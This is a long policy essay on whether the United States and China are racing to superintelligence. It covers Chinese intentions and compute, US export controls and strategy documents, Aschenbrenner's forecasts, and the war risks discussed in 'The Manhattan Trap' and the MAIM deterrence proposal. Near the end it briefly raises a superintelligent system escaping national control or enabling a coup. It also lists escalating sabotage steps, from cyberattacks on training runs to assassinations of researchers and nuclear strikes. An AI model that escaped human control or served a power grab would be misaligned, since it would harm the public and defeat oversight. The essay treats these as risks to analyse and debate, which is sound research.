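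In July 2026 Xi gave his most substantive speech on AI so far, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He praised open-source development and said that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* interprets him as treating AI as a normal technology. On that view, spreading AI as widely as possible conflicts little with keeping it safe, just as a country can want both fast internet and good cybersecurity. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, similarly found in September that Chinese officials were intent on widespread domestic use that they could monitor and steer.

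But the language in China has been changing. In October 2025 Jared Perlo reported for NBC News that superintelligence was becoming a topic of discussion there, and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but cite his report as evidence against their view. According to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, the party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned in November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

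Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. It does show that the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is central to Aschenbrenner's argument, has reached the party's leading theorists. But the article treats an intelligence explosion as a danger, which is closer to Karnofsky's caution frame than to a call for China to get there first, though it does not call for slowing down either.

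### What the companies are after

The companies provide more evidence for the Believer's view. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, has said "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu held a summit in Beijing called AGI-Next. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists speakers from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent.

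Some of them are also working on self-improving AI, the step that matters most to Aschenbrenner. Chow (2026), in *China races against US for AI’s holy grail*, reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap there. jacquesthibs reports that by November Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist had called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Aschenbrenner is right about how an intelligence explosion begins, a Chinese company could start one without instruction from Beijing.

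It is less clear what the companies expect to win. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI the company's ultimate goal, defining it as AI able to perform more than 80% of human capabilities. His reason was commercial. He argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry because wages make up half of world output. Amadori and colleagues count Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies in general believe in AGI but have not yet taken superintelligence seriously. A company that expects a very profitable product will hurry to build it, but it has no particular reason to think that finishing second would mean national defeat.

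Chinese researchers also disagree more than American ones about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think a true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, has said that nobody yet knows how to reach AGI. For anyone who agrees with Zhu, a robot factory is part of the effort to build AGI, so that effort is even harder to separate from ordinary industrial policy.

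Investors have been much less committed than the founders. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion by 2026, including its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. When Alibaba promised $52.4 billion over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, ChinaTalk called it the largest such investment ever by a private Chinese company. That was about $17.5 billion a year, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. Kyle Chan's *China is running multiple AI races*, published by Brookings, describes Chinese developers as racing along other axes of progress (efficiency, adoption and physical integration) because of their government's priorities and the constraints on their industry.

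### How far behind is China?

Low spending could mean that the Chinese do not believe in AGI, or that they cannot buy what they need to build it. ChinaTalk's Believer blames American export controls and thinks Chinese companies would build huge clusters if they had the chips. The Skeptic answers that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across many small and often underused sites. By this account, the companies were short of chips but also lacked the conviction to concentrate the ones they had.

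The shortage of chips is real, though. In early 2025, according to the Skeptic, nobody in China was building clusters as large as the American ones. Lily Ottinger of ChinaTalk, who had visited Chinese laboratories, said in July 2026 that their researchers were still short of compute. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, argues in the Transformer article that Chinese laboratories have fewer advanced chips and less money, so it would make no sense for them to bet everything on scaling up compute. If so, their low spending is weak evidence that they doubt AGI.

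Spending gives a rough measure of the gap. By ChinaTalk's figures, Amazon, Microsoft and Google together spent $206 billion in 2024, about 12 times as much as Alibaba planned to spend in a year. This overstates the gap between the two countries because it compares three American companies with one Chinese company. In a hypothetical case, a country with a tenth of its rival's compute would need two years to reach the rival's present level if it increased its compute by half an order of magnitude a year, the trend that Aschenbrenner used.

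China is much closer to the United States in models than in computing, and its best models trail the American frontier by months. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, ended a period in which American laboratories had seemed to be pulling away. ChinaTalk's Jordan Schneider still called it "pre-Mythos", meaning it could not match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which the company had restricted in April. So on that measure the lag was at least three months. More efficient training and distillation from American models probably explain part of why the gap in models is smaller.

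In a race to superintelligence, the gap in computing power may matter more than the gap in models. The intelligence explosion Aschenbrenner describes requires enough chips to run millions of AI researchers and their experiments. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as much compute, that country can run about ten times as many copies. China could therefore stay a few months behind the United States in the models it releases and still be much further behind in automating research at that scale.

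US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also says that the Chinese "are trailing substantially", in a clip included in a podcast episode that Brookings (2026) released in June. In another clip, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Only Burgum's statement implies that China is trying to win, but the two are compatible because China could be trying to win even from far behind.

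### What would a national programme look like?

Amadori and colleagues mention some signs of growing government interest, including an announced investment of 1 trillion yuan in AI and robotics. They also cite reports that the authorities had warned leading Chinese AI figures not to travel to the United States, where someone might press them for confidential information or detain them as bargaining chips. A government would protect the makers of any strategic technology in the same way, so the warnings show that Beijing values these people but not what it wants them to build.

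Evidence is useful here only if it is more likely when a programme exists than when it doesn't. In odds form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there is a programme ÷ chance of it if there isn't)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that Beijing has a national programme to reach superintelligence first. Large investments in chips might have a 95% chance of happening with such a programme and an 80% chance without one, since the government wants a chip industry anyway. Learning of the investments would then raise the estimate only to about 23%. Suppose the person instead learns that Beijing is discouraging companies from buying American chips that are available to them. If that has a 20% chance of happening with a programme and a 60% chance without one, the estimate falls from 20% to about 8%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a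 long list of Chinese investments can barely change a careful observer's estimate.

The example about foreign chips is close to what ChinaTalk described in July 2026. American chips were again on offer, but Beijing preferred its companies to do without them and make their own. This makes sense for a government that expects AI to develop over decades, but it would be a strange choice for one that thought the contest would end by 2030, unless it was sure that Washington would soon cut off the supply again.

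ChinaTalk suggested in 2025 that radically centralised resources and a change of tone in public statements could together be a sign that China had begun to race. Rendall and colleagues look for secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race. The table lists other signs that follow from the same reasoning.

| Sign of a national programme | Why ordinary industrial policy would not explain it | What was visible in 2026 |
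|---|---|---|
| The state gathers chips from many companies into a few huge clusters | Factories and hospitals do not need their computing in one place | No concerted move to centralise compute |
| Laboratories stop publishing their best model weights | Publication wins customers abroad but also hands the model to rivals | Moonshot planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 |
| The government takes over a laboratory or isolates its staff | Companies can serve the domestic market without this | Travel warnings, but no known takeover |
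| Leaders set superintelligence as a goal, with a date and a budget | AI+ already covers the economic uses | A promise to "explore" paths to general AI |
| Beijing buys every foreign chip it can get | Buying abroad undercuts the domestic chip industry | A preference for self-reliance |

Publishing model weights is especially hard to reconcile with a race for a decisive strategic advantage. A government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would not let a company give it to the Pentagon for free. It might, however, be willing to publish a weaker model while withholding a better one. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk noticed that, in an October 2025 document, the Chinese internet regulator told agencies not to put state secrets into AI models that were not cleared for them, which implies that some models are cleared.

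Zhang has also described how a real programme might begin. A Chinese laboratory builds a model far better than its predecessors, the state takes it for its own use and partly nationalises the company, and the public gets a weaker version. Three of her colleagues each gave this a 15% chance. One of them, Aqib Zakaria, thought the government would first have to learn how good the model was, and he doubted that regulators test for dangerous abilities. Zhang thought regulators were in close enough contact with the laboratories to know how good it was anyway.

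A programme on this scale would be hard to hide for long. Foreigners could miss a committee or a secret budget, but they would probably notice a data centre large enough to compete with the biggest American ones, or that a laboratory that used to publish everything had suddenly stopped. They would have less warning if a company already had the model, because the state could take control of it within weeks.

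## How far did the race argument shape American policy?

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI first, though no one had yet found such a programme in China. Eight months later the Trump administration published an AI strategy called "Winning the Race". Some of the policy is older than the essays of 2024 and some of it contradicts them, although the proposal and the strategy both came soon enough after the essays to look like their result.

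### What was already under way

American officials began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, almost two years before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*. AI companies started to change their language at about the same time. Werner (2024) observed in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that the leading laboratories and their investors used to stress what AI could do for all of humanity, but had increasingly described its development as a zero-sum game over the previous two years. Aschenbrenner wrote the fullest version of an argument that people in his industry were already making.

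The *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the clearest case of coincidence. President Biden issued it on October 24, 2024, less than five months after Aschenbrenner's essay and within two weeks of Amodei's. But his executive order of October 30, 2023 had already told his staff to write it, as the Washington think tank CSIS points out in *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*. That was seven months before the first of the essays appeared, so they can't have prompted the memorandum.

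They could still have influenced its contents, since drafting continued through the summer. Some passages would fit easily into *Situational Awareness*. The Biden administration warned that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors", who might soon spend more on AI research than American companies could match without help. It told officials to speed up permits for data centres, clean power and transmission lines, and to find ways to process visas faster for people working on sensitive technologies. The intelligence agencies had 180 days to identify the points in the AI supply chain that a foreign power was most likely to attack. But Altman had asked for more data centres, more power plants and better security that July, and many officials had their own reasons to want the same things.

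The memorandum's three objectives also differed from Aschenbrenner's, since none of them was to reach superintelligence before China. They were to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security while respecting civil liberties, and to build a stable international framework for governing AI. The administration wrote that it would judge American success partly by leadership in creating global norms. It made the AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, the companies' main contact for voluntary tests of new models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

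### A Manhattan Project for AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. Its twelve members voted unanimously for its *2024 Report to Congress*, delivered on November 19, 2024. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

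Under their proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", which the government reserves for its most urgent defence programmes. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a company that makes chips or gas turbines might have had to serve the AGI project before its other customers.

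Of all the official proposals, this one looks most like Aschenbrenner's. The report was current as of October 11, 2024, four months after his essay, so the essay could have influenced it. Amodei's essay came out that same day, too late to have had much effect. But Aschenbrenner wasn't the first to make the comparison to the Manhattan Project. Altman had reportedly used it in 2017, when he told intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project". The commissioners also left out the part of the plan that Aschenbrenner thought most urgent, which was stopping China from stealing the result. Both of their measures would instead speed up construction. It seems likely that his essay made the idea more respectable in Washington, but the resemblance alone doesn't prove it.

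The journalist Garrison Lovely criticised the proposal on the day it came out, in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, who advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, had told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely looked for evidence of this in the commission's report, which has 793 pages and 344 endnotes. He found only a handful of references to AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States race to build it, and very little analysis of China's intentions beyond summaries of its wish to develop its AI industry. According to the report, the Communist Party has long wanted to lead the world in AI, but that is a different goal from building AGI. Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment.

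Lovely also found mistakes that made him doubt the commission's grasp of the subject. The report refers several times to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and describes the company OpenAI as "a closed model". The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. In a single sentence, the commissioners define it both as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, which is roughly AGI, and as AI that surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is superintelligence. A programme that stopped at AGI might cost far less and be far less dangerous than one that went on to superintelligence, and Congress could not tell from the text which it was supposed to fund.

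Lovely's own evidence about China was not very strong either. He relied partly on the Chinese government's 2017 AI plan, which set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030, and which he considered ordinary industrial growth. But a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders wanted after ChatGPT. The commissioners had also received classified briefings and could put what they learned in a classified annex, so they may have known more than they published. But they were publicly asking Congress for an enormous programme, so it was up to them to show that it had a rival. Evidence that has since emerged about Beijing's aims mostly supports Lovely.

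The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied to Lovely by asking what America would do with its lead if it raced and got AGI a year before China. It could try to wreck Chinese AI projects by hacking or bombing them, sell China a licence, or just enjoy the economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern thought that people who had no answer had no reason to race. Aschenbrenner's answer was to use the lead to bargain from overwhelming strength. The commissioners did not address the question in their recommendation.

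Congress did not set up the programme. Two of the commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, were still explaining the idea to Axios (2025) the following February.

### "Winning the Race"

By then Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 order and told officials to change policies that might hold back AI. In June 2025 the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. On July 23 the administration released its own strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*, which begins by claiming that America is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. According to Asia Times, the plan contains more than 90 policy actions and compares the contest to the space race. In a statement quoted in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'*, Trump called achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security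 imperative.

This resembles Aschenbrenner's argument, but the prize is different. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and benefit economically and militarily from doing so. A country wins that contest by having the most customers, so the plan promotes exports of the American "AI technology stack", including chips and models. Aschenbrenner wanted to restrict access to the best technology, because he thought the winner would be the country that reached superintelligence first and kept control of it.

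The plan is also strongly deregulatory. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Under the first, officials were to cut regulation and remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance on AI risk. Deleting those words seems unlikely to help the United States compete with China. The administration was removing similar language from many other policies, so it probably used the race to justify a change it already wanted. The essays of 2024 do not call for this kind of deregulation either, and Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take far more control over the laboratories.

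Some members of the administration came closer to the race argument itself. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, quote Vice President JD Vance's worry that if America paused to work on safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." They also quote Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly because "speed wins" and considered moving too slowly a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth shared Aschenbrenner's urgency but not his reason for it, which was to gain a lead that would let the country slow down at the dangerous moment.

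The word "superintelligence" is no longer useful evidence of what officials believe, because a federal document about "super intelligence" may now concern an ordinary chatbot. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" throughout the government, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence". Trump told reporters that the new term was more accurate, but added, "Sometimes it might be too super." His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). In early December, some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

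### What the companies wanted

In *When the chips are down* (2026), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and his colleagues studied technology companies as power brokers. These companies have found the race argument useful in Washington, often for purposes that have little to do with superintelligence.

In 2025 the industry's main target was state law. Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Arbel and Tokson, two law professors, collected the arguments in favour. The head of a trade association called the moratorium "important in the race against China", a lobbyist complained that a "state-by-state system will only slow us down", and advertisements warned against letting China get the upper hand. Senator Ted Cruz argued more generally that America would beat China by out-innovating it, and that European-style rules would get in the way.

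The companies had a reasonable complaint. A developer that sells the same model in every state would prefer one set of rules to fifty, even if China did not exist. But none of the statements that Arbel and Tokson quote estimates how long a state law would delay a developer, and without an estimate nobody could judge whether the law endangered a lead. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the budget bill. Amodei had also opposed the moratorium, in a New York Times article, although he wanted democracies to stay ahead of China.

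OpenAI made a similar argument about copyright. In its March 2025 suggestions for the White House's Action Plan, the company wrote that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could train on any data they liked and American companies could not rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Access to data does affect how good a model is, but OpenAI was also defending itself against copyright suits from newspapers and authors, so it had a lot of money at stake whatever China did.

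Arbel and Tokson think a race is the wrong metaphor for competition in AI. They argue that the space race ended when somebody reached the moon, but military competition in AI has no such endpoint unless one country conquers or permanently disables the other. Knowledge about AI also leaks, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months after OpenAI released o1. In business, customers switch easily between models, so the first company to build a good one may not keep its customers. Arbel and Tokson accept that an American lead is worth having, but they want the government to treat it like a lead in medicines or cars and weigh each rule's benefits against its drawbacks. They object to the race metaphor mainly because it makes that weighing seem too risky.

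Their argument is less convincing on AI that improves itself. They expect diminishing returns and think a rival would soon catch up once its own systems also began improving themselves. If the returns did not diminish quickly, even a temporary lead could be very large while it lasted. Aschenbrenner is concerned with that case, so their argument is much stronger against the Action Plan's version of the race than against his.

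### Anthropic's two scenarios

Five days before their article appeared, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), the most detailed statement of the race argument by any AI company. It describes two versions of the year 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. Democracies set the rules for AI, and China has reason to cooperate on safety. In the other, Chinese companies have stayed only a few months behind by getting hold of American chips and copying American models. The Chinese government then uses AI more widely than the Americans do and sells cheap systems to much of the world.

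Anthropic wanted the government to stop chip smuggling, the use of American chips in foreign data centres, and leaks in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wanted the government to punish Chinese companies that copy American models through distillation, and to help American companies sell AI abroad. The paper cites a study that put America's potential advantage in compute at about 11 to 1 if the controls were tightened.

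The company qualifies the race argument on some of the points that Arbel and Tokson attack. It writes that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, and describes an ongoing contest on four fronts: the quality of models, their use at home, their sale abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It calls the first the most important because it expects the best models' abilities to change competition between countries more than anything else, and to drive adoption and sales. It also argues that a lead in compute turns into a lead in algorithms, since a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. It disagrees here with Arbel and Tokson, who expect algorithms to spread no matter who discovers them. The two sides are closer on chips, since Arbel and Tokson concede that a country can hold a lead in lithography for decades because it depends on factories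 and on skills that are hard to write down.

Anthropic's stated reasons are that AI could make repression much easier for the Chinese government, that it could shift the military balance, and that a close contest would push developers on both sides to release models before testing them properly. Its recommendations would also help its business. Chinese companies sell cheaper competitors to its models, and it has accused three of them of running distillation campaigns against it, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. It would have reason to want distillation stopped whatever its views on dictatorship. But a company can benefit from a policy and still be right about it. The weak point in Anthropic's case is that the two scenarios leave out many others, such as one where China builds its own chips faster because it cannot buy American ones. The paper considers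 this possibility and finds little evidence for it.

Nvidia used the national interest to argue for the opposite policy. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Each company favoured the version of the race in which its own products helped America win. Huang has a point if the winner is the country whose technology everybody uses, as in the Action Plan, but selling chips to China is about the worst thing an American company could do if the winner is the country with the most compute when AI starts to improve itself.

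### Selling chips to a rival

The government went back and forth between these versions. In May 2025 the Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's attempt to control where American AI chips went. In December, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip used to train and run AI models. The Commerce Department eased its licensing rules in January 2026. The agreement routed the chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff before they went on to China (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026).

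US officials licensed the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, according to records that a House committee released in November (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, had pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips faster, three people told The Information (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

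Most of the chips never reached a data centre in mainland China, because Beijing would not let them in. The first deliveries came in August, under China's own case-by-case import licences, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Washington had allowed each approved company up to about 100,000 chips, but by November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 each, while some 600,000 sat in storage in Hong Kong. On November 17, the week after Huang resigned, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on October 25.

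These sales are the best evidence that the race argument did not control American policy. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive within a few years and decide the balance of power would not have sold its only serious rival hundreds of thousands of the chips needed to build it, least of all for a 25% tariff. The sales make more sense if Trump thought of AI as a valuable industry in which America should sell as much as possible. Beijing's refusal suggests that it was thinking about industry too.

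Policy changed direction again in mid-November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced controls on Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries. Until then, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could legally rent time on one in, say, Malaysia. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for chips that go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the customer is a qualifying American company. The rule took effect on November 19.

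Anthropic had asked for almost exactly this rule in May, and had named Alibaba and ByteDance as companies that reportedly trained their best models in South-East Asia. But the request doesn't prove that Anthropic was responsible for the rule. Officials at the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and they may have had their own reasons for closing an obvious gap. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, mentions worldwide attention to chips diverted to China and the prospect of intense scrutiny from Congress.

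### Aschenbrenner's forecasts

Aschenbrenner predicted both how the technology would develop and how the government would respond, so his political predictions can be checked against events. Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's forecasts with what had happened by May 2026. The table adds what happened to export controls afterwards.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | What had happened |
|---|---|
| The government runs an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | No such project was publicly known |
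| The leading laboratories "voluntarily" merge their work | They were still competing with one another |
| Congress spends trillions of dollars on chips and power | Private investors paid for most of the construction |
| Democracies form a coalition to build AGI | Washington made separate deals with individual countries |
| Export controls become stricter | They became looser in 2025 and early 2026, then stricter in November 2026 |
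| America keeps its AI clusters out of Middle Eastern dictatorships | Washington approved 70,000 advanced chips for companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia |

The last row is especially awkward for him. He had asked whether anyone would have put the Manhattan Project in the Emirates, assuming the answer was no. The Trump administration allowed a version of that, with a site there meant to grow to 5 gigawatts.

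Aschenbrenner was more accurate about the general direction of policy. The government became a large customer of the AI companies, and the Defense Department signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. In November 2025, a year after the commission had asked for a Manhattan Project for AI, Trump launched the Genesis Mission with an executive order that made the same comparison. The order put the Energy Department's national laboratories to work on AI for scientific research. But the mission is meant to speed up science, and it did not put the private laboratories under government command or move their researchers to a secure site, as Aschenbrenner had envisioned when he invoked the Manhattan Project.

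Dubach thinks Aschenbrenner extrapolated politics as if it followed trends like those in computing, although coalitions depend on less predictable decisions. Aschenbrenner expected officials to act once they believed that superintelligence was close and would be decisive, so a simpler possible explanation is that most of them did not believe it. They may still come to believe it, since he gave the government until 2028 to act.

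## Does the race argument make war more likely?

The Trump administration has said it wants global dominance in AI, but it has also licensed the sale of hundreds of thousands of AI chips to China. A Chinese official could find support in these actions for almost any view of American intentions. If he plans for the worst, he will want more chips, more secrecy and perhaps a way to disable American data centres. An American official who hears of these plans may then conclude that China is hostile and ask for the same things.

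Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. Steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe and provoke a response. Robert Jervis, who published a classic account of it in 1978, thought it was most severe when governments could not tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. In the RAND collection she wrote with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps gives the early nuclear age as an example. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions, and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

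AI makes the security dilemma worse. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show how good the models inside it are, and the same building might be used to serve hospitals, design drones or automate AI research. Still, most security dilemmas lead to expensive arms build-ups rather than war. The race argument adds the claim that whoever finishes second will be at the winner's mercy, which gives the country that is behind a reason to fight before the race ends.

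### The Manhattan Trap

Gideon Futerman had criticised Aschenbrenner's essay for putting the nation ahead of humanity. In December 2024, he and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, instead accepted Aschenbrenner's premises in *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). They assume that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care most about their own survival. They then ask what a rival would do.

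The advantage is decisive only if it arrives suddenly and defeats nuclear deterrence. If it arrived gradually, other countries could build their own systems or interfere in time. So a nuclear-armed government that sees an American project nearing completion expects to lose its main protection against conquest. Resistance will be useless once the project succeeds, so if the government is ever going to use force, it has to attack the data centres and chip factories before then.

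China might try a cyberattack or a conventional strike, short of all-out war, and hope that the United States would not risk its own cities by answering with nuclear weapons. That would be a terrible gamble, but on these premises waiting would also be risky. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

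Aschenbrenner's main remedy, much tighter security, does not solve the problem. If China can steal the results, it keeps pace and the American lead disappears. If it can't, it has lost a peaceful way of catching up and has more reason to attack. Moving the work to a few secure sites also makes an attack easier, because there are fewer targets to hit.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China's leaders might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might hide its project, but it would need enormous data centres and a lot of electricity, which are hard to conceal. Finally, China might leave the project alone because it expected to win. That would require a very close race, so the United States would not have the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner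 wanted for safety work.

The first of these is more plausible than they allow. Chinese leaders have mostly treated AI as an industrial technology, and American companies have commercial reasons to build superintelligence even without a rival. An American project might therefore get quite far before Beijing became alarmed, but by then it would be almost finished, leaving very little time to negotiate.

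War is the first danger on their list. A country that avoided war could still lose control of a system stronger than its own armed forces. Even if the country kept control, the system might destroy its democracy.

This last point follows from the same premise as the others, since a system that can defeat China's army can probably defeat the American one. The few people in charge of it, whether company executives, a project director or part of the security establishment, would have a decisive advantage over everybody else in the country, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think that the system would have to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers can. Working out which orders it should refuse takes political philosophy and public debate as well as engineering, and a secret crash programme leaves little room for philosophy or debate. They doubt that any safeguards could contain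 so much power.

Unlike nuclear weapons, obedient robots and perfect surveillance would be very useful for governing a country. The fact that American presidents have commanded nuclear weapons since 1945 without turning them on Congress is therefore weak evidence that they wouldn't turn these tools on it. The danger would exist even if a single company built superintelligence with no foreign rival. Racing makes it worse because it leaves less time to design safeguards and gives officials an excuse for secrecy.

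### Could both countries hold back?

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face what game theorists call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does, but would rather race if the other races. They illustrate this with made-up scores:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **You hold back** | You get 10 | You get 0 |
| **You race** | You get 2 | You get 1 |

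Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10q on average, and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better whenever q is above one ninth, or about 11%. With these scores, either government could be far from certain that the other was keeping an agreement and still do better on average by holding back.

The result depends on valuing racing alone at 2. Aschenbrenner would value it much higher, because he expects a country with a comfortable lead to win safely and use its victory well. If racing alone is worth 8, the threshold rises to one third. If it is worth more than 10, racing is better whatever the rival does, and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both race even though both would prefer that neither did. So people who seem to disagree about whether cooperation is realistic may instead disagree about how good winning would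 be.

Root (2026) is less optimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. In his game models of the race, sabotage is the dominant strategy for both countries, and pre-emptive strikes add to the instability. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds dangers that build up for everyone, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Katzke and Futerman treat the threat of attack as a reason not to race. Three months later, in March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed using that threat to keep the peace. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, calls the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI at the time.

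The name MAIM refers to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a country that tried to gain dominance through superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert operations to spoil a training run and, if those failed, physically damage the data centres. Knowing this, no country would make the attempt. Hendrycks and colleagues think that the great powers are already more or less in this position and should try to make it stable. They oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because it relies on rivals accepting permanent inferiority when they could act to prevent it.

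Oscar Delaney, who analysed the proposal for IAPS, lists the steps China might take in order of severity:

1. Cyberattacks on training runs and data centres
2. Sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables
3. Frequent assassinations of leading researchers
4. Conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid
5. Small nuclear strikes on the same targets
6. Nuclear explosions high above the United States that destroy electronics across much of the country

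The proposal conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to make security as strict as possible. Sabotage can deter a project only if rivals can see what it is doing and attack it. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should therefore want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and should not want the strictest possible cybersecurity. Aschenbrenner would point out that a rival who can break in to sabotage a model can probably steal it.

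Michael Mazarr of RAND raised several objections, first with two colleagues and then in an essay of his own. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that either country would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. The speed of progress also matters, because a rival may notice very fast progress too late, and may be able to keep up with slow progress without needing to attack. Delaney thinks the most likely pace is in between, over months or years, which would give China time to react. But he adds that many influential people in China doubt that language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might watch the right laboratories and still misjudge what they saw.

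There is also no obvious point at which to attack. The United States could reach superintelligence through many training runs, each only slightly larger than the last and none as unmistakable as a nuclear strike. Delaney replies that a threat can work without a clear limit. NATO has never told Russia exactly which aircraft or drones it would shoot down, yet Russia is more careful than it would be if NATO never responded. A rival could also begin with minor sabotage and show by each response where its limits are. That seems reasonable if the contest lasts for years, but in an intelligence explosion lasting a few months, the two governments might not have time to understand each other's signals.

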